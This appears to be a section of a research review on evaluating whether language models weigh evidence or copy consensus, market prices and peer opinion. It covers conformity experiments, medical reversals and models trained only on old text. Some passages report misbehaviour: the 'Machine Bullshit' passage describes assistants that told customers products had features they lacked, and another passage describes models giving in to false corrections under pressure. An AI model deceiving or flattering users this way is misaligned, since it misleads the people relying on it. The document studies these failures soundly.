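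Evaluators can get better evidence by changing the price they show the system. Suppose the market price is 40 percent, and the evaluator shows the system 40 percent in some runs and 60 percent in others, with the same news articles. If the system copies the price, its forecast will rise by 20 points. If it reached 40 percent from the articles, its forecast may move a little, because a price is evidence, but should stay much closer to 40 than to 60. When an evaluator can't rerun the system, the most useful questions are those whose price changed sharply in the ten days before the due date. A forecast that matches the old price and doesn't reflect the news since then was probably copied from the prompt.

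### Majority opinion against documents and data

Experiments in 2026 came closer to the crossed design. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Pradhan and Goley gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They varied how well one source supported its estimate and how many of the other three agreed with it. They measured the result with an index:

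index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (the chosen source's estimate − average of the other sources)

The index is 0 if the model's answer matches the others' average and 1 if it matches the chosen source's estimate. If the others average 82 percent, the chosen source is a lone dissenter at 49 percent, and the model answers 55 percent, the index is 0.82.

A lone dissenter who gave only a figure had almost no influence. When the dissenter described a sound method with valid statistics, the index rose to 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.58 for GPT-5.4, but only to 0.24 for Qwen 32B. Most of these models therefore moved a long way from the majority when the dissenter offered better support, which a model that only copied the majority would not do.

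However, the models responded to the appearance of evidence rather than its soundness. In some versions, the dissenter reported an impossibly precise result, with a margin 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, where a correct one would be about 3.5 points wide. The index for Opus 4.5 was 0.67 with these impossible statistics, almost the same as with valid ones. When Pradhan and Goley showed the models the dissenter's claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models identified this particular flaw at least 95 percent of the time.

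Adding a checklist of the specific statistical errors to look for made several models give less weight to the dissenter, even when the statistics were valid. Pradhan and Goley describe this as blanket scepticism, but two models did distinguish somewhat between valid and impossible statistics. The checklist lowered the index for Opus 4.5 by 0.39 with impossible statistics and 0.18 with valid ones, and for GPT-5.4 by 0.22 and 0.04. An evaluator running the crossed experiment should therefore vary the quality of the evidence as well as its direction, because otherwise a model that is swayed by technical language will look like one that follows the facts.

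*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to a single forecast that contradicts the data. Small open models read a series of risk measurements, or a description of one, and predicted whether the next value would be high or low. The prompt also contained a forecast from an outside tool, along with a statement that the tool had analysed the same observations. The forecast was always wrong. When it came after the observations, Qwen3 and Gemma models often scored close to zero, although the observations alone were enough to answer correctly. Llama and Mistral models were misled much less.

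Other experiments use the model's own knowledge as the evidence instead of documents. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer questions, then showed them only the answers of six simulated peers and asked again. The models abandoned a correct answer 15.6 percent of the time when the peers were split and 62.9 percent of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. When all six peers were correct, the rate at which the models fixed a wrong answer rose from 32.7 to 51.5 percent. The two increases are hard to compare because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder.

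The models also varied widely around the average. When peers were unanimous, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5 percent of its correct answers and fixed 98.2 percent of its wrong ones, so it followed the group almost regardless of its first answer. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4 percent and fixed 5.0 percent.

A model's earlier view matters even when only one answer is on offer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how probable twelve models found an answer before and after someone proposed it. They describe the change with this equation:

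log-odds afterwards = *k* × log-odds before + pull of the proposal

Bayes's theorem requires *k*, the multiplier on a model's earlier log-odds, to be 1, since new evidence adds to those log-odds and does not shrink them. On arithmetic questions, every model measured had a *k* between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model with a *k* of 0.4 gives a claim a 10 percent chance, hearing the claim from someone else raises this to 29 percent even if the model gives the speaker no credit. The crossed experiment should therefore include a run with neither evidence nor opinion, and questions on which the model's starting view differs. Without these, the evaluator could mistake a tendency to discount earlier conclusions for respect for opinion.

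### When moving towards opinion is justified

One objection to all these experiments is that reported opinion is itself evidence. Six people who agree may well be right, so a model that gives up its answer for theirs may be reasoning well. How much weight their opinion should get depends on how reliable and independent they are, but Qu and colleagues gave their models only the peers' names and, in some runs, a job title. A large effect of opinion shows poor judgment only if it is larger than the peers' reliability and independence justify.

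An evaluator can answer the objection by controlling how much weight the reported opinion deserves. For example, the evaluator can toss a coin to decide whether to show an optimistic or a pessimistic panel, and say so in the prompt. The reported opinion then has no connection to the facts, so a good reasoner should not change its answer in response. Any remaining effect comes from something other than evidence, such as a tendency to repeat numbers in the prompt. The evaluator should check separately whether the model understood the note about the coin toss, and compare the results with runs that leave the note out.

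The other way is to state the crowd's record and how its members formed their views. Bayes's theorem then gives the correct shift, here for a model that starts at 50 percent:

| What the model learns about the opinion | Correct shift in log-odds | Correct new probability |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss selected it | 0 | 50% |
| One source, right 55% of the time | 0.20 | 55% |
| One source, right 95% of the time | 2.94 | 95% |
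| Three independent sources, each right 65% of the time | 1.86 | 86% |
| One source, right 65% of the time, and two copies of it | 0.62 | 65% |

The crossed experiment compares opinion in favour with opinion against, so its correct effects are twice these shifts. A model is following the majority if opinion affects its answers by the same amount in every row. If the effect rises and falls with the correct effects, the model is using opinion as evidence, even when its answers change a lot in some rows.

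Models differ widely in how much they use a source's stated record. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting reports, one from a source that had been right 7 times out of 8 and one from a source that had been right 4 times out of 8. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time, as it should when the records are the only basis for choosing. The swap changed Kimi K2.6's choices by 88 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33 and GPT-5.4's by 6. It had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choices, although that model correctly identified the better source 99.5 percent of the time when asked directly.

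In two older Qwen models of the same size, a clear rule for weighing evidence increased the effect of exchanging the records by 39 and 47 points. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a model will use a record just because it can state that record, or that a model that fails to use a record will always fail to do so.

The label on a source can itself also influence a model's answer. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) presented unanimous answers as coming from friends, experts or other language models, and varied this label separately from whether the answers were right. Answers attributed to human experts influenced the models more than answers attributed to other language models. An evaluator measuring how much a model uses a source's track record should therefore keep the label fixed.

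*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) provides the most exact test of how models handle independence. Models received six reports, three from each of two sources, on a question with two possible answers. Each report was right 65 percent of the time. The prompt gave the parameters that determined how strongly errors were correlated within each source, so Bayes's theorem gave the correct probability. Three matching reports from one source were worth three independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.7 when the errors had a correlation of 0.3, and one when the reports were copies.

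Shao and colleagues then told the models to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, this instruction increased the average squared distance between the correct probability and the answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.044. A perfect reasoner's error would have risen by the same amount if it had obeyed the instruction, so both models must have been almost exactly right without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but it improved by 0.030 when they were copies. Without the instruction, its answers about copied reports must have been off by at least 17 percentage points on a typical question.

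Models do less well with ordinary news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 percent of claims when three outlets carried copies of the same report, and none when told in a note that all three came from one source. With the same note, acceptance went from 71 to 74 percent for Llama 3.2 and from 90 to 82 percent for phi4, both small models. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a government registry contradicted a social media user whose claim appeared twice. Telling Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition weakened the influence of the repeated claim but did not remove it.

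Questions without a right answer provide a further check. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) gave models an initial preference in a vote among 20 participants, then showed them that their peers preferred the other option. Neither option was objectively correct, so a model that changed its vote could not have been using its peers' views as evidence about a fact.

### What models assert and what they represent

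The crossed experiment measures what a model states, and training can change what a model states without changing its internal estimate to the same degree. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in shopping assistants based on Llama 2 and Llama 3. The assistant saw information showing that a product had the feature a customer wanted, that it lacked the feature, or that this was unknown. Another model then classified what the assistant told the customer. They compared the assistants before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

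The association between what the assistant had been told and what it claimed fell from 0.575 before this training to 0.269 afterwards, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the information fully determines the claim. The share of answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent when the product lacked it, and from 20.9 to 84.5 percent when nobody knew.

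With training, the difference in the log-odds of a "yes" between products with and without the feature fell only from about 4.0 to 3.0, while the average of the two log-odds rose from about 0 to 2.3. The trained assistant still responded to the facts, but training had added a strong bias towards the answer customers wanted, whatever the facts were. Every customer wanted the feature, so the experiment varied the evidence but not the desired answer. A fully crossed version would also include customers who hoped the feature was absent.

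Liang and colleagues also estimated the assistants' internal beliefs from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice options. They concluded that the assistants' commitment to reporting the truth had declined more than their knowledge of it. However, these probabilities measure internal beliefs only indirectly, and both models are several generations old.

A model can also repeat an opinion under pressure and return to its earlier answer once the pressure is removed. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, pressed small open models to accept false corrections of facts they had answered correctly. They followed up 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B had given in. The model answered 16 correctly with the whole argument still in the conversation, and 42 when they replaced the argument with the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. The Qwen and DeepSeek models they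 tested showed no clear difference.

Changing the wording of the pressure also changed how often models gave in. An evaluator should therefore word each reported opinion in several ways, and should ask the question again in a new session without the opinion before concluding that the model has changed its view.

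## Questions on which scientific opinion later reversed

The crossed experiment uses invented evidence and invented panels, but real science also has cases in which specialists agreed on a claim that later research overturned. A model that copied the consensus of the time would get questions about these claims wrong, while one that weighed the evidence could get some of them right, but only where evidence against the claim already existed.

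### Stomach ulcers

Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. In the 1970s most doctors blamed them on excess acid, which they linked to stress, diet and heredity. Drugs that reduce acid healed most ulcers, though the ulcers usually came back after treatment stopped. Few doctors suspected bacteria, partly because they expected stomach acid to kill them. Doctors also had evidence from a 1954 study in which the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined stomach samples from more than a thousand people and found no spiral bacteria, though he used a stain that shows them poorly.

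Evidence against this view began to emerge in 1979, when Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in a stomach sample. Warren and a colleague, Barry Marshall, then studied 100 patients and reported in *The Lancet* in 1984 that 58 had the bacteria, including all 13 with duodenal ulcers. This association didn't show that the bacteria caused ulcers. Many carriers had no ulcer, and the bacteria might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but no ulcer.

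In 1988 Marshall and colleagues published a trial of 100 ulcer patients. Within a year, ulcers returned in 21 percent of the patients who had lost the bacteria and in 84 percent of those who still had them. In 1992 David Graham and colleagues published a randomised trial that compared antibiotics plus an acid-reducing drug with the drug alone. Duodenal ulcers returned in 12 percent of the patients who received antibiotics and 95 percent of those who received only the acid-reducing drug. In February 1994 a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

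A model trained only on the literature up to 1984 should have treated the bacterial explanation as a serious possibility. One trained on the literature up to 1988 should have rated it likely that antibiotics would stop most duodenal ulcers from returning, about six years before the panel said so. A model whose probability barely changed until 1994 would have been following opinion. Testing for this therefore requires knowing when a model's answer changes, which a correct answer today does not show.

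### Hormones and heart disease

No decisive evidence on hormone therapy existed until a large trial produced it. By the 1990s, hormones for postmenopausal women were the most commonly prescribed medications, according to *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019). Doctors hoped that the hormones would prevent heart disease, because studies that followed women who chose to take them had found much less heart disease among them. A 1991 report from the US Nurses' Health Study put the risk of major heart disease 44 percent lower among women taking oestrogen.

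There were already grounds for doubt. Women who took hormones tended to be wealthier and healthier to begin with. Diana Petitti and colleagues reported in 1987 that hormone users also died less often from accidents, suicide and murder, which hormones were unlikely to prevent. In 1997 Elina Hemminki and Klim McPherson pooled 22 small trials designed for other purposes and found no sign that hormones protected the heart, although the numbers were too small to rule it out. In 1998 a trial of 2,763 women with heart disease found no overall benefit.

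The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 mostly healthy women to combined hormones or a placebo. It stopped that trial in 2002, after about five years. The hormone group had 164 heart attacks and deaths from heart disease, compared with 122 in the slightly smaller placebo group. A companion trial of oestrogen alone found no significant effect on heart disease.

Before 2002 the evidence justified less confidence in hormone therapy than the consensus held, but not a confident forecast that it would harm healthy women. If the consensus gave a 90 percent chance of a benefit and a careful reader gave 50 percent, their Brier scores on the result were 0.81 and 0.25. A forecast of 5 percent would have scored better than either, but partly by luck, and forecasts that extreme would have scored badly on other questions. A model should get credit for justified doubt here even if it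 did not predict the reversal.

### How often established practices fail a trial

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010 for tests of established medical practices. It counted a *reversal* whenever an established practice proved no better than a lesser one. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 reversed it, 138 reaffirmed it and the other 79 were inconclusive.

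Herrera-Perez and colleagues extended the search to three journals and later years, and found 396 reversals in 3,017 randomised trials. Their headline rate of 13 percent is a share of all the trials, including 1,373 that tested new practices and so could not have reversed anything. Among the other 1,644, the rate is 24 percent. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applied a similar method to cancer journals.

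| Journals searched | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 (one of them only from 2011) | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Leading cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

These rates cover only practices that researchers chose to test and whose results appeared in a leading journal. Researchers seldom fund a large trial of something nobody doubts, and editors may prefer surprising results, so these practices are probably less well founded than the rest. The rates are therefore a poor guide to the chance that any given medical belief is false, and an even poorer guide for beliefs in physics or chemistry.

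Some reversals on these lists did not overturn a consensus. Herrera-Perez and colleagues include practices that doctors had adopted only intermittently. One example is vitamin A for newborns in Africa, which an advisory group supported although the World Health Organization considered the evidence insufficient. Two of the 20 examples they summarise concern the same heart operation, so the 396 reversals are not all of separate practices. Systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a question, confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive about 109, and the other 78 had no review. An evaluator who draws test questions from such a list needs to check what specialists believed before each trial.

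### Tests of models on revised verdicts

Systematic reviews also supply questions whose official answer has changed. The Cochrane Collaboration, an international organisation that produces such reviews, updates many of them as new studies appear. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, turned 16,501 Cochrane abstracts into questions with three possible verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed on 512 of those. One was whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers wanted larger trials, and by 2019 they thought the drugs might have a small benefit.

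Most of the changes were modest ones, to or from "not enough information." That was the older verdict on 237 of the 512 questions and the newer verdict on 160. No question is in both groups, since every verdict in the set changed, so the other 115 went directly from supported to refuted or the other way. Those 115 are about 7 percent of the questions Cochrane had reviewed more than once.

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models for verdicts from memory and scored the answers against both the older verdicts and the newest ones. Six of the eight matched the older verdicts better, by up to 4.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100. They conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge. The results support this only weakly, because the models scored between 26 and 36 on both sets of verdicts, and picking one of the three possible verdicts at random would score about 33.

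A model that tends to give the same answer regardless of the question can also appear to have outdated knowledge. The table shows how often a model would match each set if it gave the same answer to all 512 questions.

| Answer to every question | Matches the older verdict | Matches the newest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 30% | 43% |
| Refuted | 24% | 26% |
| Not enough information | 46% | 31% |

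A cautious model would thus seem out of date and an optimistic one up to date, even if neither had been trained on any of the reviews. Models do differ from reviewers in how cautious they are. *MedREQAL* (2024), an earlier dataset from the same group, found that models struggle to conclude that there is not enough evidence.

There is better evidence that the training text contains outdated knowledge. Vladika and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for the titles of the reviews and found that older reviews appeared more often because they had had more time to spread across the web. A model that weights claims by how often they appear would therefore lag behind a change of opinion.

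In a successor study from October 2026, *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues collected 1,709 changes to recommendations in clinical guidelines. For each change, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for the current advice. Another model graded whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything that had changed.

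| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

The shortfall comes mostly from omitting details rather than repeating the old advice. Only 5.9 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content, while 41.5 percent left out part of the change, such as a condition on who should get a treatment. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers chosen to include many failures, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the revised evidence lowered the share with outdated content to 4.3 percent but did not significantly raise the share that included the whole change.

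### Knowing about a reversal and foreseeing it

Both sets of questions mainly test whether a model has learned the newer consensus or can apply it. A model could get nearly full marks either by copying the 2026 guidelines word for word or by working through every trial. To test foresight, an evaluator has to ask for the 2026 answer from a model that has only the evidence available in an earlier year.

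Telling a model to ignore later knowledge will not achieve this. As described earlier, Li and colleagues found that telling models to ignore what they knew closed only about half of the gap in their scores. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that later knowledge is especially hard to suppress when it is connected to the question only by cause and effect. For example, a model asked to answer as a doctor in 1985 whether ulcers might be infectious may avoid mentioning the Nobel Prize that Marshall and Warren won in 2005, but its answer may still be influenced by it.

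In an astronomy experiment, Mao (2026, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*) had several systems propose research questions from papers published before a cutoff, then checked whether later papers had answered each question or refuted its premise. One proposed question challenged a finding that a distant planet's atmosphere contained very little water, and three later analyses refuted that finding. Mao repeated the experiment with four cutoffs between 2010 and 2024. Papers published after the last cutoff could not have been in the language model's training data.

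When the language model wrote the questions alone, the oldest of the four periods was the only one in which it picked premises that were later refuted. Those reversals had had the most time to enter its training data. A program that chose questions from the structure of the published evidence, and used the language model only to word them, picked such premises in all four periods. In a comparison of 125 questions from each method, later papers refuted the premises of 13 percent of the program's questions and none of the model's. Some of the weak claims were evidently detectable in advance, but the model's success with the oldest ones looks more like memory.

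### Models that have read only old text

The most direct solution is to train a model only on text from up to the chosen date. Researchers call such models *vintage* or *historical*. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and training data that ends at 1913. It also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with several cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

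One could ask talkie, for instance, how likely it is that the continents have moved. Alfred Wegener had published the case for continental drift by 1915, but most geologists rejected it until the 1960s. A model family like Ranke-4B could also show whether a model's answer changes when new evidence enters its training text or only when scientific opinion changes.

The tests so far are more basic. Levine and colleagues measured the probability that talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The probability fell for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found the same kind of fall in several vintage models, while a modern Llama model assigned about the same probability to events from every decade. They also asked the models to explain 1,744 events and had a modern model grade the answers. In the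 table, the higher figure in each range covers answers with correct information about the event, and the lower figure covers only those that also gave the correct year.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff it could explain | Events after the cutoff it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (chat version) | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (best version by year) | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
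| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2–1.2% | 0.0–0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0–0.5% | 0.0% |

The last column is less reassuring when compared with the column before it. A model that can explain hardly any events from its own period would explain few later ones even if its training text were full of them. If TypewriterLM recalls leaked events about as readily as those from its own period, its 0.6 percent implies that about 3 percent of the later events had leaked into its training text.

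Later text can get into the training data through dating errors. A library may record a journal under the year it began, so a filter for books before 1913 lets through volumes printed decades later. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such a volume. Modern introductions and footnotes in old books also let in later text. An earlier version of talkie could list Franklin Roosevelt's laws, and the current one has some knowledge of the Second World War and the division of Germany. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 contains some later data. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), which describes a very small model tuned on astronomy from before Copernicus, also reports that filtering documents by their catalogue details could not guarantee that modern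 knowledge was removed.

Modern opinion can also leak into a model without any modern document. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its answers, and acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically. A rater that preferred modern-sounding science could pass on today's consensus in the same way. Luo and colleagues guard against this by accepting only training answers in which every word appears in the old source passages or on a short list of function words.

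The other limit is the model's ability, because little old text exists in digital form and scanning errors spoil much of it. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. On a test of everyday common sense, talkie scored 49.8 percent, about the same as GPT-2 XL from 2019. A right answer about continental drift from such a model would be interesting if leakage could be ruled out, but a wrong answer would mean little because the model may be too weak to follow the argument.

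Results also depend on how the evaluator asks the question. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, ranks talkie first when it scores the probability a model assigns to an authentic period answer. When the models had to write their own answers, talkie scored 32.9 and the commercial model Kimi K3 scored 66.6. Style can determine the probability a model assigns to a long answer, so an evaluator who compares the probabilities of "the continents are fixed" and "the continents drift" may learn which sentence sounds more like 1930. It is safer to ask the model, in period language, to state how probable a claim is.

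Medical reversals mostly happened after all of these cutoffs. Finance researchers have built models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 onwards, to test trading strategies without hindsight. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports versions with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), that score within a few percentage points of leading open models on standard tests. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) found that its models correctly named no president or major event from after their cutoffs, though a check on famous events would miss a trial result that had leaked into the training data. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides a model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained partly on scientific papers. These models fill in missing words and cannot hold a conversation, but comparing them year by year could help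 to show when published opinion changed.

Researchers could ask a model whose training data ends at the end of 2000 about the hormone trial of 2002. The ulcer case falls between the cutoffs of the vintage models and those of the financial models, so testing it would require a new model trained on text up to the mid-1980s.

### Why the test needs claims that held

Even with a strong model and a clean training cutoff, an evaluator needs to include claims that held up as well as claims that were later overturned. Otherwise, a model that rejected every consensus would score 100 percent. With nine similar claims that held up for each one that was overturned, that model would score 10 percent, and a model that always repeated the consensus would score 90 percent.

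How a more discerning model compares with the copier also depends on the mixture. The model in the last column of this table rejects 60 percent of the claims that were later overturned and 10 percent of those that held up.

| Share of claims that fell | Copier | Rejects everything | Discerning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 40% (one general journal) | 60% | 40% | 78% |
| 24% (three general journals) | 76% | 24% | 83% |
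| 13% (cancer journals) | 87% | 13% | 86% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 87% |

With *r* for the share of claims that fell, the model beats the copier only if:

rate of rejecting claims that fell / rate of rejecting claims that held > (1 − *r*) / *r*

The left side is 6 for this model. The right side is 1.5 when 40 percent of the claims were later overturned and 9 when 10 percent were. A total score alone therefore provides very little information when the evaluator chose the mixture of claims. Evaluators should report the two rates on the left separately.

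Asking for probabilities also helps, because a yes-or-no format forces the model to overstate its confidence. When 10 percent of claims fall, a claim that the discerning model rejects has a 40 percent chance of falling, and one that it accepts has a chance of about 5 percent. Reporting those figures gives it an average Brier score of 0.074, which is better than the 0.09 for a copier that gives every claim a 10 percent chance of falling.

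The claims that were later upheld should resemble those that were later reversed in subject, date, fame and strength of expert support, but not in strength of evidence, because a good model should respond to that difference. The simplest way to get a fair set is to take every trial of an established practice in a given journal and period, whatever its result. The 146 reversals and 138 reaffirmations that Prasad and colleagues counted form such a set, and the evaluator can ask about each practice as of the day before the trial was published. All the questions should be worded the same way, since a question such as "Is it really true that stress causes ulcers?" suggests that the answer is no.

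The evaluator should ask the model to forecast the trial's result as well as grade the evidence. According to *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), models can internally represent how strong the evidence is without showing it in the grades they give.

Even a careful list of claims that have held up is provisional. *Hakken* (2026), which describes a system for predicting discoveries, points out that an unconfirmed prediction can't be marked false, because the discovery may not have happened yet. A model's doubt about an accepted claim may likewise prove correct later. A question about a particular trial avoids this problem, because the trial's results come out on a known date.

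### When the answer key is the newer consensus

Many of these tests use later expert opinion as the truth. A model that rejects a revised guideline because it has found a real flaw is therefore marked wrong. The newer opinion is usually better founded than the older one, so the answer key still has some value. But every error in it favours a model that copies current opinion, which is the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

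A reversal can later be reversed, as happened with breast screening. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list a 2006 British trial as a reversal of the advice that women should have mammograms in their forties. Deaths from breast cancer were 17 percent lower in the screened group, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 34 percent lower to 4 percent higher). The trial's final report, in 2020, found a significant 25 percent reduction in these deaths over the first ten years. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended mammograms every two years from the age of 40. A model that defended screening for women in their forties would have been marked wrong in 2006 and right in 2024.

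What settles the question therefore matters as much as when it settles.

| What settles the question | Example | Role of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A count of events in a trial, with the measure fixed beforehand | Heart attacks in each group of the hormone trial | Almost none |
| A pooled estimate from several trials | The combined effect of compression stockings after a stroke | Reviewers choose which trials to include |
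| Reviewers' conclusion | A changed Cochrane verdict | Reviewers judge whether the evidence is sufficient |
| A revised guideline | A recommendation in the set built by Zeng and colleagues | A committee decides |
| Someone's reading of later papers | The premises in Mao's astronomy test | The reader decides |

Readers of later papers can disagree a great deal. Mao had two people label the same 90 items, and their agreement was only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most advanced language models agreed with one another at 0.60. An evaluator who used only models as judges could easily have mistaken this agreement for accuracy, although Mao's comparisons between methods came out the same way with three different judges.

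A measured outcome lets an evaluator avoid grading by later opinion only if the question is about the measurement. "Will the hormone group have fewer heart attacks than the placebo group in this trial?" has an answer that no later change of opinion can alter. The answer to "Does hormone therapy prevent heart disease?" still depends on judgment, because the women in the trial were 63 on average and specialists still disagree about whether hormones affect younger women differently. For ulcers, the equivalent question is whether fewer patients will have another ulcer within a year if they are given antibiotics. An evaluator can put that question to a model trained only on text from before 1989 and grade the answer against the recurrences that Graham and colleagues counted.

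## Predicting study results before they are published

Past reversals of consensus are hard to use as test questions because almost every current model was trained on text that includes the newer conclusion. A study that has not yet reported avoids this problem because no text contains its result. Unlike most prediction market questions, the question it asks is scientific, and the answer often arrives within months. Researchers can also write down their predictions before the result comes in, which gives the evaluator a dated record of the consensus.

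DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, argued for systematically collecting forecasts of study results. Recorded forecasts show whether a result was surprising, and they may stop people from dismissing a study as unimportant because it found no effect. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that gathers these forecasts. The projects received 53,298 forecasts in total, and results were available for 66 projects. The average forecast predicted the results quite well, but forecasters tended to expect larger effects than the studies found. Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters. Expertise in the study's field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

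Because experts tend to overestimate effect sizes, a model can beat them without using any information about the particular study. Suppose their forecasts are 50 percent too large on average. A model that copied each forecast and cut it by a third would usually do better than the experts. An evaluator should therefore also compare the model with expert forecasts that have been reduced to correct for the average overestimate in earlier projects.

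### Picking the real abstract

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They built a benchmark, BrainBench, from abstracts that one journal published in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with a different finding, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases", but kept the background and methods the same. The test-taker had to pick the real one. For a language model, the team counted the version with lower perplexity as its choice. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text.

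The models averaged 81.4 percent accuracy in predicting study results, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 neuroscientists. The neuroscientists' accuracy was 66.2 percent on the fifth of their answers for which they reported the most expertise.

But 63.4 percent is the average score of individual neuroscientists, and a consensus can score much higher. If each neuroscientist had a 63.4 percent chance of being right on every item and their errors were independent, a majority vote of five would score 74 percent and a majority vote of 15 would score 86 percent, which is higher than the models' score. Real neuroscientists share many errors, so voting would help less than this. Still, the comparison doesn't show whether the models beat the field's combined expectation.

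There is better evidence that the models succeeded where experts failed. The neuroscientists and the models mostly found different items hard. The correlation in difficulty was only 0.15 between the two groups, compared with 0.75 between one model and another, so the models were probably right about many results that most of the neuroscientists got wrong. The neuroscientists also knew things the models did not. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, a follow-up on the same benchmark, found that adding a person to a team of models always improved its accuracy, provided the team weighted each member's answer by confidence.

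The correlation may also be low because the models used clues in the text that people overlook. One possible clue is that an edited sentence may read slightly less naturally than the original. But when Luo and colleagues showed the models only the altered sentences, accuracy dropped sharply, so clumsy editing cannot explain most of the result. Another possible clue is in the background, because researchers write the whole abstract after they know what they found. An opening that explains why a decrease would matter, for example, hints that the study found one. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench. This suggests that general pattern-finding helps on the test, which may not require anything like a scientist's reasoning from method to result, though it doesn't prove that the models relied on such clues.

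### Predicting the size of an effect

In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer survey questions as a representative sample of Americans might. They took the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions as the predicted effect. Over 476 effects from 70 experiments, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, as good as or better than that of human forecasters. The final study, published in 2026, reported that the correlation stayed high for experiments that were not public before GPT-4's training cutoff. It also reported that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, so the model roughly equalled the consensus. GPT-4 predicted effects that were too large, but correlation does not measure this error, since predictions exactly twice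 the size of the real effects would have a correlation of 1.

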